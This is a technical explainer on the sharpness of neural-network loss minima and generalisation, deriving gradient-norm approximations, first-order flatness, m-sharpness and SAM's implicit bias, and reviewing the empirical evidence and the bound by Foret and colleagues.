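# Sharpness of loss minima as a predictor of generalisation: the gradient-norm approximation, the robust-loss bound and the empirical record

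## What sharpness and generalisation mean

The sharpness of a neural network is how much its error on the training data can rise when its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, change by a small amount. Researchers call a solution flat if the error hardly rises and sharp if it rises steeply. An idea from the 1990s holds that flat solutions do better on data the network has never seen. It has led to theorems, training methods and many conflicting measurements. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the idea as a heuristic.

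### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

A network with weights w takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. A loss function scores each output, with higher scores for worse ones. The training loss, L_S(w), is the average score over the n training examples. Training searches for weights that make this loss small, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the downhill direction on a small random batch of examples and takes a step that way.

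People want a network to have a low population loss, L_D(w), which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Researchers cannot compute this loss, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is L_D(w) − L_S(w). Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small gap does not mean either loss is low. A network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, but both of its losses are high.

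Most modern image classifiers have far more weights than training examples. Fitting n examples places roughly n conditions on k weights, and if k is much larger than n, they leave most of the network's behaviour undetermined. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs, where each input is a list of d numbers. It follows that a network with 2(n + m) + d weights has some setting that labels all n training images correctly and m other images all wrongly. In their experiments, a classifier with about 1.6 million weights learned random labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 100% on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level.

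Networks trained on correct labels can also fit the training set equally well but differ in test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained one architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels from two kinds of starting point. Both versions reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 84.8% when training started from ordinary random weights and 56.0% when it started from weights that had been fitted to random labels. The second starting point was deliberately chosen to harm generalisation, but Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found a smaller difference without such interference. One of their networks reached 99.99% training accuracy whether each step used 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, but its test accuracy was 89.2% with the smaller batches and 87.3%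 with the larger ones.

Training loss cannot distinguish such solutions. Sharpness is an attractive alternative because measuring it requires only the training data, but it is less clear how much there is for sharpness to explain. Martinetz and Martinetz (2022) showed in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* that, under certain conditions, the fraction of zero-training-error solutions that are bad shrinks exponentially as n grows. If that holds for real networks, ordinary training may avoid the worst solutions because they are rare.

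### Slope and curvature

With a single weight, the training loss is a curve. Its first derivative is the slope and its second derivative is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises nearby. If the loss near a minimum at w₀ is ½a(w − w₀)², the curvature is a, and moving the weight by 0.1 from w₀ raises the loss by 0.005 when a = 1 and by 0.5 when a = 100.

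With k weights, the gradient is the vector of the loss's k first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length, the gradient norm, is the slope in that direction. The Hessian is the k × k matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along k mutually perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction, and the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues.

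Two weights are enough to see how this works. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and give it one training example with input 1 and target 1. With squared error the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², a surface that *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) uses as its illustration. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the solutions form a curved valley floor. At any point on it the Hessian has the rows (2w₂², 2) and (2, 2w₁²), and its eigenvalues are

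0 and 2(w₁² + w₂²).

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley floor, and the other eigenvalue to the direction up the walls. The steepest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), yet the model multiplies the input by exactly 1 at both points, so it computes the same function. The rescaling counterexamples to the idea that sharpness predicts generalisation developed from this fact.

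A "sharp minimum" in a large network is flat in most directions. Huang and Deng report that trained networks typically have a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many near zero, and that their solutions form connected sets instead of isolated minima. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around their sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space.

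### Sharpness and robust loss

The standard definition fixes a radius ρ and asks for the worst that can happen within it. Writing ε for the change in the weights and ‖ε‖ for its length,

sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε), minus L_S(w).

In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.1, this is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1). Average-case sharpness replaces the maximum with the mean rise in training loss when random noise is added to all the weights.

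Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, relate sharpness to the Hessian. Near a minimum and for small ρ, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times its trace, where ρ is now the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders, so a claim about sharpness is incomplete unless it specifies which one is used. For example, one network with a million weights might have a single eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at zero, while another has a million eigenvalues of 0.001. The first is far sharper in the worst case, but the second is sharper on average because its trace is 1,000, compared with 100 for the first.

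Away from a minimum, the gradient is not zero. Its effect on the loss averages out over random perturbations, but for small ρ it dominates the worst-case increase, so sharpness is roughly ρ times the gradient norm. The gradient norm can therefore be used to approximate sharpness with little compute.

Robust loss is the highest training loss anywhere within the radius. Since L_S(w) does not depend on ε, adding and subtracting it gives

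max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) = L_S(w) + [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w)],

or in words, robust loss = training loss + sharpness. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, use this rewriting to bring out the sharpness term in their theorem, which bounds population loss by robust loss plus a further term. Their training method, SAM, aims at low robust loss too.

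Low sharpness alone does not make a solution good. If both weights of the small network are zero, it outputs 0 for every input and its training loss is 1. With ρ = 0.1, its sharpness is 0.01, half that of the best solution at (1, 1), but its robust loss is 1.01 because robust loss includes the training loss. Comparisons of sharpness therefore make sense only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

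### Flat minima and short descriptions

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented the core of the idea at a 1994 conference and gave it its classic form in *Flat Minima* (*Neural Computation*, 1997). They drew on minimum description length, the principle that the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down along with its errors. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had applied that principle to neural networks in 1993, but their version required a good guess before training about how the weights would be distributed.

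The conference paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, builds the argument from precision. Choose a tolerable training error. Around any weights that meet it, draw the box within which all the weights can shift at once without breaking the tolerance, and call the half-width of the box along weight i Δᵢ. A wide box means that rough values will do. If a weight lies somewhere between −8 and 8 and may be off by ½ either way, there are 16 distinguishable settings and 4 bits pick one out. If it may be off by only 1/1024, there are 8,192 settings, which takes 13 bits. Up to a constant, the whole network costs

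B = Σ −log Δᵢ

bits, so the largest box gives the shortest description. Their algorithm minimises training error plus a multiple of B. Flatness here means the volume of a region, which is a different quantity from the largest eigenvalue, although both fall under the same word.

They tested it on a small noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the lowest achievable error rate is 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while ten trained for flatness ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. But the flat networks also ended with only one active hidden unit each, so the experiment doesn't show whether flatness helped or whether a smaller network would have done just as well.

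Hochreiter and Schmidhuber name two premises of the argument. Minima of the training error must lie close to the weights one would favour after seeing all the data, and those favoured weights must not need high precision. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to better generalisation. The theorems in classical learning theory that support simplicity concern the size of the class of models that training may choose from. Description length also depends on the encoding. In the two-weight network, for example, the same function needs more precision when written as (10, 0.1) than as (1, 1).

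### The shifted-loss picture

A second intuition, probably the one most people have in mind, is easier to draw. The training set is only a sample, so the population loss surface differs slightly from the training loss surface. If the difference is a small sideways shift, it raises the loss much more at the bottom of a narrow valley than at the bottom of a wide one.

*ZENITH* (2026), a paper on a training method of that name, puts this into symbols. Suppose that L_D(w) ≈ L_S(w + Δ) for some small shift Δ. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero, so the first term of the Taylor expansion that survives is the curvature term ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian. That term is at most half the largest eigenvalue λ times the squared length of the shift:

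L_D(w) − L_S(w) ≤ ½ λ ‖Δ‖².

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the supposition at the start. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nobody has given a principled reason for it. They sketch an alternative in which the population loss equals the training loss plus some irregular function of the weights. The generalisation gap at a solution is then the value of that function there, which can easily be larger at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

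The drawing hides a further assumption, that the shift is equally long for flat and sharp solutions. This fails even when a line y = wx is fitted by least squares to n noisy points. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error, the noise has variance σ², and the inputs have mean square a. The loss then has curvature a, and the difference between the fitted weight and the true one has variance σ²/(na). This difference raises the expected loss by ½ · a · σ²/(na) = σ²/(2n), an amount that doesn't depend on the curvature. A flatter loss determines the weight less precisely, so the shift is longer, by exactly enough to offset the lower curvature.

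None of this refutes the link between flatness and generalisation. It does mean that the picture is no evidence for it.

### Accompanies, guarantees, causes

Writers on the subject conflate three claims: that low sharpness accompanies good generalisation, that low sharpness guarantees it, and that lowering sharpness causes it. Any of these can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

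To test whether low sharpness accompanies good generalisation, researchers train many networks on the same data, rank them by each measure and compare the rankings. The result depends on which networks they include. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that common methods for improving generalisation, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test results. Networks that differ in those settings could therefore show the opposite relationship from networks that differ only in batch size. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a high correlation across all models from a weaker hypothesis, that the models with the very lowest sharpness generalise well, regardless of how well sharper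 models generalise.

One flat network that fits its training data but fails on the test set is enough to refute the claim that flatness guarantees generalisation. A sharp network that generalises well shows only that flatness is unnecessary. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found many flat networks that generalise badly. They trained networks on fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and measured flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around each solution, always using the training loss on the small sample. Networks trained on only that sample had the largest volumes and generalised badly, while networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes and generalised far better.

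This rules out the unqualified guarantee, but not a theorem with an extra term that is large when examples are few, like the one Foret and colleagues prove. Such a theorem may still be of little use in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model class's flexibility, appears in valid bounds yet typically correlates with generalisation in the wrong direction.

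Testing the causal claim requires training the same network on the same data with and without pressure towards low sharpness, then comparing test error. Keskar and colleagues changed the batch size instead, which may affect generalisation in other ways. SAM comes closer to the required test because its stated objective includes sharpness. But SAM may also change other things about the solution, so the sharpness of the finished network has to fall along with the test error. Mason-Williams and colleagues list SAM among the methods that often produced sharper minima in their experiments. Where that happens, lower sharpness at the end of training cannot explain an improvement in test error.

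## Derivation of the gradient norm as an approximation to sharpness

Computing a network's sharpness exactly requires finding the point of highest training loss in a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights. The gradient norm takes only one gradient computation. A Taylor expansion relates the two quantities, but it also shows that the gradient norm is a poor substitute for sharpness near the end of training, when researchers usually want to compare networks.

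### The linear term

Write g for the gradient of the training loss at the weights w, and H for the Hessian there. For a small change ε in the weights,

L_S(w + ε) ≈ L_S(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε.

The linear term gᵀε is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's derivative times its change. The quadratic term is half the curvature in the direction of ε times the squared length of ε. Making ε ten times shorter makes the linear term ten times smaller and the quadratic term a hundred times smaller. So wherever the gradient is not zero, the linear term dominates once the radius is small enough.

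The linear term equals ‖g‖ ‖ε‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the move. It is largest when the move points along the gradient and uses the full radius. With ĝ = g/‖g‖ for the unit vector along the gradient, the worst move is ε = ρĝ, and it raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖. Hence

sharpness ≈ ρ‖g‖.

Foret and colleagues build SAM on this calculation. Each update moves the weights by ρĝ, computes the gradient at that point, and applies it to the original weights.

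Euclidean length is only one way to limit the move. Suppose the limit is ‖ε‖_p ≤ ρ, where ‖ε‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |εᵢ|^p. By Hölder's inequality, gᵀε is at most ‖ε‖_p ‖g‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some move attains that value, so

sharpness ≈ ρ‖g‖_q.

‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual. If p = ∞, every weight may move by up to ρ independently of the others. The worst move then shifts each weight by ρ in the direction that raises the loss, and the approximation is ρ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If p = 1, ρ limits the total movement across all weights, and the worst move shifts only the weight with the largest absolute derivative, by the full ρ.

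The same radius allows moves of different sizes under different norms. If each of a million weights may move by up to ρ, the Euclidean length of the whole move can reach 1,000ρ. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used Euclidean radii from 0.25 to 2 but per-weight radii from 0.0005 to 0.004 when they measured the same image classifiers both ways. They also prove a version of the limit for adaptive sharpness, in which each weight may move in proportion to its size. This version multiplies each derivative by the size of its weight before taking the norm.

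### The radius at which curvature takes over

Keeping the quadratic term shows how far the approximation reaches. A move of length ρ along the gradient raises the loss by

ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² ĝᵀHĝ,

where ĝᵀHĝ is the curvature in the gradient's direction. If that curvature is positive, the two terms are equal at

ρ = 2‖g‖ / (ĝᵀHĝ).

Beyond this radius, ρ‖g‖ accounts for less than half of the rise along the gradient. The true maximum can be higher still, because a different direction may give up some slope in exchange for more curvature. For an exactly quadratic loss whose largest eigenvalue λ is positive,

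ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² ĝᵀHĝ ≤ sharpness ≤ ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λ.

The left side is the rise in loss at one permitted point. The right side adds the largest possible linear term to the largest possible quadratic term, even though a single move may not maximise both.

The loss L = ½(100x² + y²) is 100 times more curved along x than along y. At the point (0.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), with norm 1.414. The curvature along the gradient is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so the first- and second-order terms are equal at a radius of 0.056. The table compares ρ‖g‖ with the rise in loss after a step ρĝ and with the true sharpness, for that point and for two points closer to the minimum at (0, 0).

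| Point | Radius ρ | ρ‖g‖ | Rise at ρĝ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 0.001 | 0.00141 | 0.00144 | 0.00144 |
| (0.01, 1) | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.179 |
| (0.001, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.0071 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | no gradient to follow | 0.125 |

At the smaller radius, the approximation is within 2% of the true value. At ρ = 0.05, it is less than half the true value because it includes only the linear term, 0.071. Curvature along the gradient adds 0.063. The remaining 0.045 arises because the worst move, (0.049, 0.008), points about 35 degrees away from the gradient, almost along the steep x-axis.

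Moving ten times closer to the minimum, to (0.001, 0.1), makes the gradient ten times smaller but doesn't change the curvature. The two terms are now equal at a radius of 0.0056, and at ρ = 0.05 the approximation is too low by a factor of 18. Training also shrinks the gradient, so for any fixed radius the linear term is eventually no longer the larger of the two.

### At a minimum

At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the approximation is zero at every radius and only the quadratic term is left. Let cᵢ be the component of ε along the Hessian's i-th eigenvector, with eigenvalue λᵢ. Then

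εᵀHε = Σ λᵢcᵢ², with Σ cᵢ² ≤ ρ².

The sum is largest when the whole move lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ, which gives

sharpness ≈ ½ρ²λ.

The gradient norm therefore cannot rank two exact minima. In the two-weight network, it is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second solution is about 50 times sharper.

Real training runs stop short of an exact minimum, so a trained network has a small but nonzero gradient norm. We can still rank networks by this norm, but the ranking need not reflect curvature. Near a minimum w*, the gradient is approximately H(w − w*), so its norm depends on both the curvature, given by the Hessian H, and the distance from the minimum. For the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), the gradient norm is 1 at (0.01, 0), in the steep direction, and also at (0, 1), which is a hundred times further from the minimum in the shallow direction. One network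 may therefore have a lower gradient norm than another only because it trained for longer.

The vanishing gradient also affects methods for minimising robust loss. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that every global minimum of the training loss comes within order ρ² of the lowest possible robust loss. A method that minimises robust loss with a larger error than this need not end at a flat minimum.

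### First-order flatness

The gradient norm fails at a minimum because it describes the slope at one point. A natural repair is to look for the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, define

first-order flatness = ρ · max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L_S(w + ε)‖.

Despite its name, a higher value means a sharper region.

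First-order flatness is never smaller than sharpness. To see this, let ε* be the move that raises the loss most. By the mean value theorem, somewhere on the straight line from w to w + ε* the slope along the line equals the average slope over the whole line. So for some c between 0 and 1,

L_S(w + ε*) − L_S(w) = ∇L_S(w + cε*)ᵀ ε* ≤ ‖∇L_S(w + cε*)‖ ‖ε*‖.

The point w + cε* lies within the radius, so its gradient norm is at most the largest one there, and ‖ε*‖ is at most ρ. The right-hand side is therefore at most the first-order flatness. The argument needs a differentiable loss but not a small radius, so first-order flatness is an upper bound on sharpness, whereas ρ‖g‖ is only an approximation. First-order flatness can therefore replace the sharpness term in generalisation bounds, although this makes them looser.

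At a minimum of a quadratic loss, the gradient after a move ε is Hε. Its largest norm within the radius is ρλ. First-order flatness multiplies this by ρ, so it equals ρ²λ, twice the sharpness. With ρ = 0.05, first-order flatness is 0.25 at the bottom of the example valley, where sharpness is 0.125. At (0.01, 1), the two values are 0.304 and 0.179. First-order flatness is larger at a sharp quadratic minimum than at a flat one, whereas the gradient norm at the minimum itself is zero in both cases.

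For non-quadratic losses, the bound can be very loose. If a level surface has ripples 0.001 high and 0.001 apart, its steepest slope is about 3.14. At ρ = 0.05 this gives a first-order flatness of 0.157, but the loss never rises by more than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues regard this sensitivity to ripples as an advantage. They argue that several minima can fit inside the radius only if each valley is narrow, and that the highest loss in the neighbourhood does not show how many valleys there are.

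They checked how common this is by training three networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. They took ten steps of length 0.01 in each of 100 random directions from each network's final weights, and in most directions the loss had more than one local minimum. This supports their concern about sharpness, but it also undermines the exact link between first-order flatness and the largest eigenvalue, because their proof assumes the loss is quadratic everywhere within the radius, and a quadratic has at most one minimum along any line.

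The largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood is no easier to find than the largest loss. In their training method, GAM, Zhang and colleagues estimate it using a first-order expansion of the gradient norm. They take one step of length ρ in the direction Hĝ, along which the gradient norm rises fastest, and use the gradient norm at the end of that step. Their definition still measures sharpness at a minimum, but where the gradient is exactly zero the algorithm has no direction to step in, and its extra term vanishes. Zhang and colleagues also list as an open question whether a stronger measure of flatness is better for generalisation.

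### Sharpness over small groups of examples

So far a single move has had to raise the loss averaged over the whole training set. In practice, SAM computes its move from a batch, and when several processors share the batch, each may compute its own move from its own portion. Foret and colleagues introduced m-sharpness to describe what this procedure measures. Divide the training set into groups of m examples and write L_G for the average loss on group G. Then

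m-sharpness = average over groups of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_G(w + ε) − L_G(w)].

When m = n, there is one group, and m-sharpness is ordinary sharpness. Splitting the groups cannot decrease it, because each smaller group has its own worst-case perturbation instead of sharing one. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups made networks trained with SAM generalise better and made m-sharpness a better predictor of the generalisation gap. Their theorem concerns the whole training set, so it does not explain either result.

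Changing the group size also changes which property of the Hessian the measure captures. To see this, take a network with one output, let fᵢ(w) be its output on example i, and let yᵢ be the target. With squared error, the loss on the example is ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², and its first and second derivatives are

gradient: (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∇fᵢ

Hessian: Hᵢ = ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²fᵢ.

If the network fits the example exactly, fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero and the Hessian reduces to ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ. This matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖∇fᵢ‖², with eigenvector ∇fᵢ, so ‖∇fᵢ‖² is both the largest eigenvalue and the trace.

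For groups of one example, the worst-case rise on example i is then about ½ρ²‖∇fᵢ‖², or ½ρ² times the trace of Hᵢ. The Hessian H of the whole training loss is the average of the Hᵢ, and the trace of an average is the average of the traces. Therefore

sharpness with one-example groups ≈ ½ρ² · trace of H,

sharpness on the whole set ≈ ½ρ² · largest eigenvalue of H.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and fits both of its training examples. If ∇f is (10, 0) for both examples, H has eigenvalues 100 and 0. If ∇f is (10, 0) for one and (0, 10) for the other, H has eigenvalues 50 and 50. The trace is 100 in both cases, so the one-example measure is the same. Whole-set sharpness is twice as high when the gradients are the same, because a single change to the weights can then raise the loss on both examples. With n examples whose gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the largest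 eigenvalue is 1/n of the trace.

The derivation depends on a perfect fit and a single output. A ten-class classifier has several outputs, so the Hessian for one example can have several non-zero eigenvalues, and its largest eigenvalue is then smaller than its trace. An imperfect fit matters even more, because it brings back the linear term. For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its losses on two examples are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss has its minimum at w = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and 1 and cancel. With ρ = 0.1, whole-set sharpness there is 0.005. But each example's gradient norm is 1, so one-example sharpness is 0.105, of which 0.1 comes from the linear term. The average of the per-example gradient norms can therefore be large at a minimum of the total loss.

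### SAM's update as a gradient-norm penalty

If ρ‖g‖ approximates sharpness, adding a multiple of the gradient norm to the training loss can lower sharpness. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) proposes this penalty and shows that SAM is a special case of the method.

Let β be the strength of the penalty, so that training minimises L_S(w) + β‖g‖. Moving the weights changes the gradient g through the Hessian, and by the chain rule the gradient of ‖g‖ is Hĝ. The gradient of the whole objective is

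g + βHĝ.

No one can store the Hessian of a large network, but the formula only needs its product with one vector. Expanding the gradient itself around w gives

∇L_S(w + ρĝ) ≈ g + ρHĝ,

so Hĝ is approximately the difference between the gradients at w + ρĝ and at w, divided by ρ. Substituting this into the gradient of the objective gives

(1 − α) g + α ∇L_S(w + ρĝ), with α = β/ρ.

The update is a weighted mix of two gradients, one at the current weights and one a distance ρ uphill. If β = ρ, then α = 1 and the first gradient drops out, leaving SAM's update. To first order, SAM therefore minimises training loss plus ρ‖g‖, the approximation to robust loss derived at the start. For an exactly quadratic loss, SAM's update is identical to a gradient step on this penalised loss, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear in the weights.

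On this reading, SAM's radius sets both the strength of the penalty and the distance over which the method estimates Hĝ. Zhao and colleagues separate the two by tuning α, and they report lower test error in most of their comparisons when α is not fixed at 1. The distance must be small enough for the linear expansion of the gradient to hold, but not so small that the two gradients are too similar for their difference to be accurate.

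Their argument that the penalty leads to flat minima is weaker than the algebra. They start from the same mean value inequality as Zhang and colleagues, which bounds the rise in loss between two points using the gradient norm at a point between them. They then shrink the neighbourhood until only the gradient norm at w remains. That norm is zero at every exact minimum, however sharp, so the penalised objective equals the plain training loss there, and its value alone does not favour flat minima over sharp ones.

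### Which curvature SAM reduces

If SAM tends to reach some minima rather than others, the cause must be something the first-order account leaves out. To find it, Wen and colleagues assume that the solutions form a smooth surface, like the valley floor of the two-weight network, and that both the radius and the learning rate are very small. They then analyse where on that surface training ends up.

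SAM's derivation makes two approximations. It replaces the worst move with a move along the gradient, ρĝ, and when it differentiates the loss at the new point, it treats ρĝ as constant, although it depends on w. With only the first approximation, SAM would minimise L_S(w + ρĝ) exactly. Wen and colleagues prove that this favours solutions whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is as low as possible, which is a weak indicator of sharpness.

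The example valley L = ½(100x² + y²) shows why. At the point (0, 0.0001), near the minimum, the gradient points along the y-axis, the direction of lowest curvature. A step of 0.05 in that direction raises the loss by only about 0.0013, although the sharpness is about 0.125. An optimiser that measures sharpness only along the gradient can therefore make a sharp minimum appear flat by approaching it along the direction of lowest curvature.

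The actual SAM update avoids this because its uphill step has length ρ no matter how small the gradient is, so near the bottom of a valley it keeps overshooting, most of all in the steepest direction. Wen and colleagues prove that on a quadratic loss, with a small enough learning rate, SAM's weights end up jumping back and forth along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the example valley, with learning rate 0.005 and ρ = 0.05, y shrinks towards zero while x alternates between about 0.0167 and −0.0167.

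Once the gradient lines up with the steepest direction, the next term in the expansion matters. The full expansion of SAM's gradient is

∇L_S(w + ρĝ) = g + ρHĝ + ½ρ² × (the rate at which the curvature along ĝ changes with w) + smaller terms.

The first two terms act almost entirely across the valley, because the loss has no slope or curvature along the floor. The third term can have a component along the floor. When ĝ is the direction of greatest curvature, the curvature along it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and following the negative of the third term moves the weights to where that eigenvalue is smaller. This drift is slow, taking on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, where η is the learning rate, or about 4,000 steps for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

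This result is for full-batch SAM, which computes every step from the whole training set. If each step uses a single example, and the network has one output and can fit the data exactly, SAM reduces the trace instead. Near a perfect fit, the Hessian of each example's loss has only one nonzero eigenvalue, as derived above, and the example's gradient has to point along the only direction in which that loss is curved. Each step therefore lowers that example's largest eigenvalue, and the average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace.

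Results on a toy loss with four weights matched the theory. Full-batch SAM reached the solution whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was lowest, and SAM with a batch size of one reached the solution with the lowest Hessian trace. Exact minimisation of L_S(w + ρĝ) reached the solution whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue was lowest.

| Method, in the limit of small ρ and learning rate | Quantity it lowers among solutions |
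|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | largest eigenvalue of H |
| SAM with one example per step | trace of H |
| Exact minimisation of L_S(w + ρĝ) | smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H |

Most training uses batches of intermediate size, which Wen and colleagues' theory does not cover. If two examples in different batches have different steepest directions, no single position can align the gradient with both. The proofs also need a radius small enough for the expansion to hold, and it is doubtful that ρ = 0.1 is small enough if Zhang and colleagues' count of local minima is typical.

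The theory may still explain an odd result from the original SAM experiments. Foret and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without the term that SAM ignores, which accounts for the dependence of ρĝ on w. The two updates had almost the same direction during the first half of training but differed near convergence, and the network trained with the more exact gradient had the higher test error. Foret and colleagues said the reason was unclear. According to Wen and colleagues' analysis, the more exact gradient leads towards a low smallest eigenvalue and the cruder one towards a low largest eigenvalue. This is consistent with the result, although a single comparison on one architecture is weak evidence.

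### One ascent step against several

The Taylor argument implies that one step along the gradient should find nearly the highest nearby loss early in training but fall short near convergence. Foret and colleagues tested this by letting SAM take several uphill steps before each update, pulling the weights back inside the radius if they left it. They trained a wide residual network, which is a standard image classifier, and averaged the results over 20 runs for each setting. For this check, they measured the rise in the error rate on the current batch instead of the loss.

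| Uphill steps | Estimated sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Estimated sharpness, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.77% | 0.82 | 16.72% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.76% | 1.83 | 16.59% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.73% | 2.36 | 16.62% |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.77% | 2.82 | 16.60% |

For most of training, one step reached a loss nearly as high as several steps did. By the end, the five-step estimate on CIFAR-10 was 13 times the one-step estimate. Yet Foret and colleagues also write that near convergence on CIFAR-10, the maximum loss found with five steps is only about 3% higher than with one.

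The discrepancy arises partly because the two figures describe different quantities. The 3% refers to the highest value found, while the table gives that value minus the error rate at the unperturbed weights. A small relative change in the maximum can be a large relative change in the difference. But this cannot explain the whole discrepancy, because the two estimates differ by 2.09, which is 3% of the maximum only if the maximum is about 70. An error rate of 70% is implausible for a nearly converged network that misclassifies fewer than 3% of test images.

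The figures roughly agree if "3%" means percentage points. The table must be in percentage points, because an estimate of 2.26 cannot be a fraction of a batch, and its gap between one step and five is 2.1 points. With the batches of 256 images that Foret and colleagues used for CIFAR, one step adds less than half a mistake per batch on average, and five steps add about six. The absolute difference is small, but one step finds only a small part of the increase that five steps find.

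Test error hardly changes with the extra steps. On CIFAR-10 it is 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100 the extra steps lower it by about 0.1 percentage points, which Foret and colleagues consider statistically significant. SAM's benefit therefore does not seem to require an accurate search for the worst nearby point. However, the table does not show that networks of very different sharpness generalise equally well, because each row comes from networks trained with that number of steps. A five-step search around the one-step networks might have given a value other than 2.26.

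In the example valley, a second step would have nearly found the worst move. From (0.01, 1) with ρ = 0.05, the gradient at the end of the first step points within about 3 degrees of the worst move, compared with 35 degrees for the original gradient. Moving the full radius from the starting point in this new direction raises the loss by 0.1787, and the largest possible increase within that radius is 0.1792. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports a similar improvement on real loss surfaces, where the gradient after one uphill step points towards the local maximum more accurately than the original gradient does, though still only roughly.

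The same paper argues that further steps can make the direction worse, and that this is why multi-step SAM gives disappointing results. Its evidence that the direction can worsen comes from a two-dimensional test function designed to imitate a complicated landscape, so it shows that the problem is possible, but not that it occurs in trained networks.

A longer search is practical for measuring sharpness than for training with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues use an ascent method that adjusts its own step size and find that 20 steps are typically enough for the estimate to converge.

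## The bound on test loss by the worst training loss nearby

Researchers can estimate robust loss from the training data, but not population loss. Foret and colleagues prove an inequality that links the two, and they present it as the motivation for SAM. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. For any radius ρ and failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples,

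L_D(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) + C,

where

C = √( [k log(1 + a‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/δ) + smaller terms] / (n − 1) ) and a = (1 + √(log n / k))².

The first term on the right is the robust loss. The complexity term C depends on the number of weights and on the length of the weight vector relative to the radius, but not on the shape of the loss surface. In a large network, a is almost exactly 1. A larger radius lowers C and raises the robust loss. The inequality holds for any weights that training produces, provided that adding random noise to them does not lower the population loss on average.

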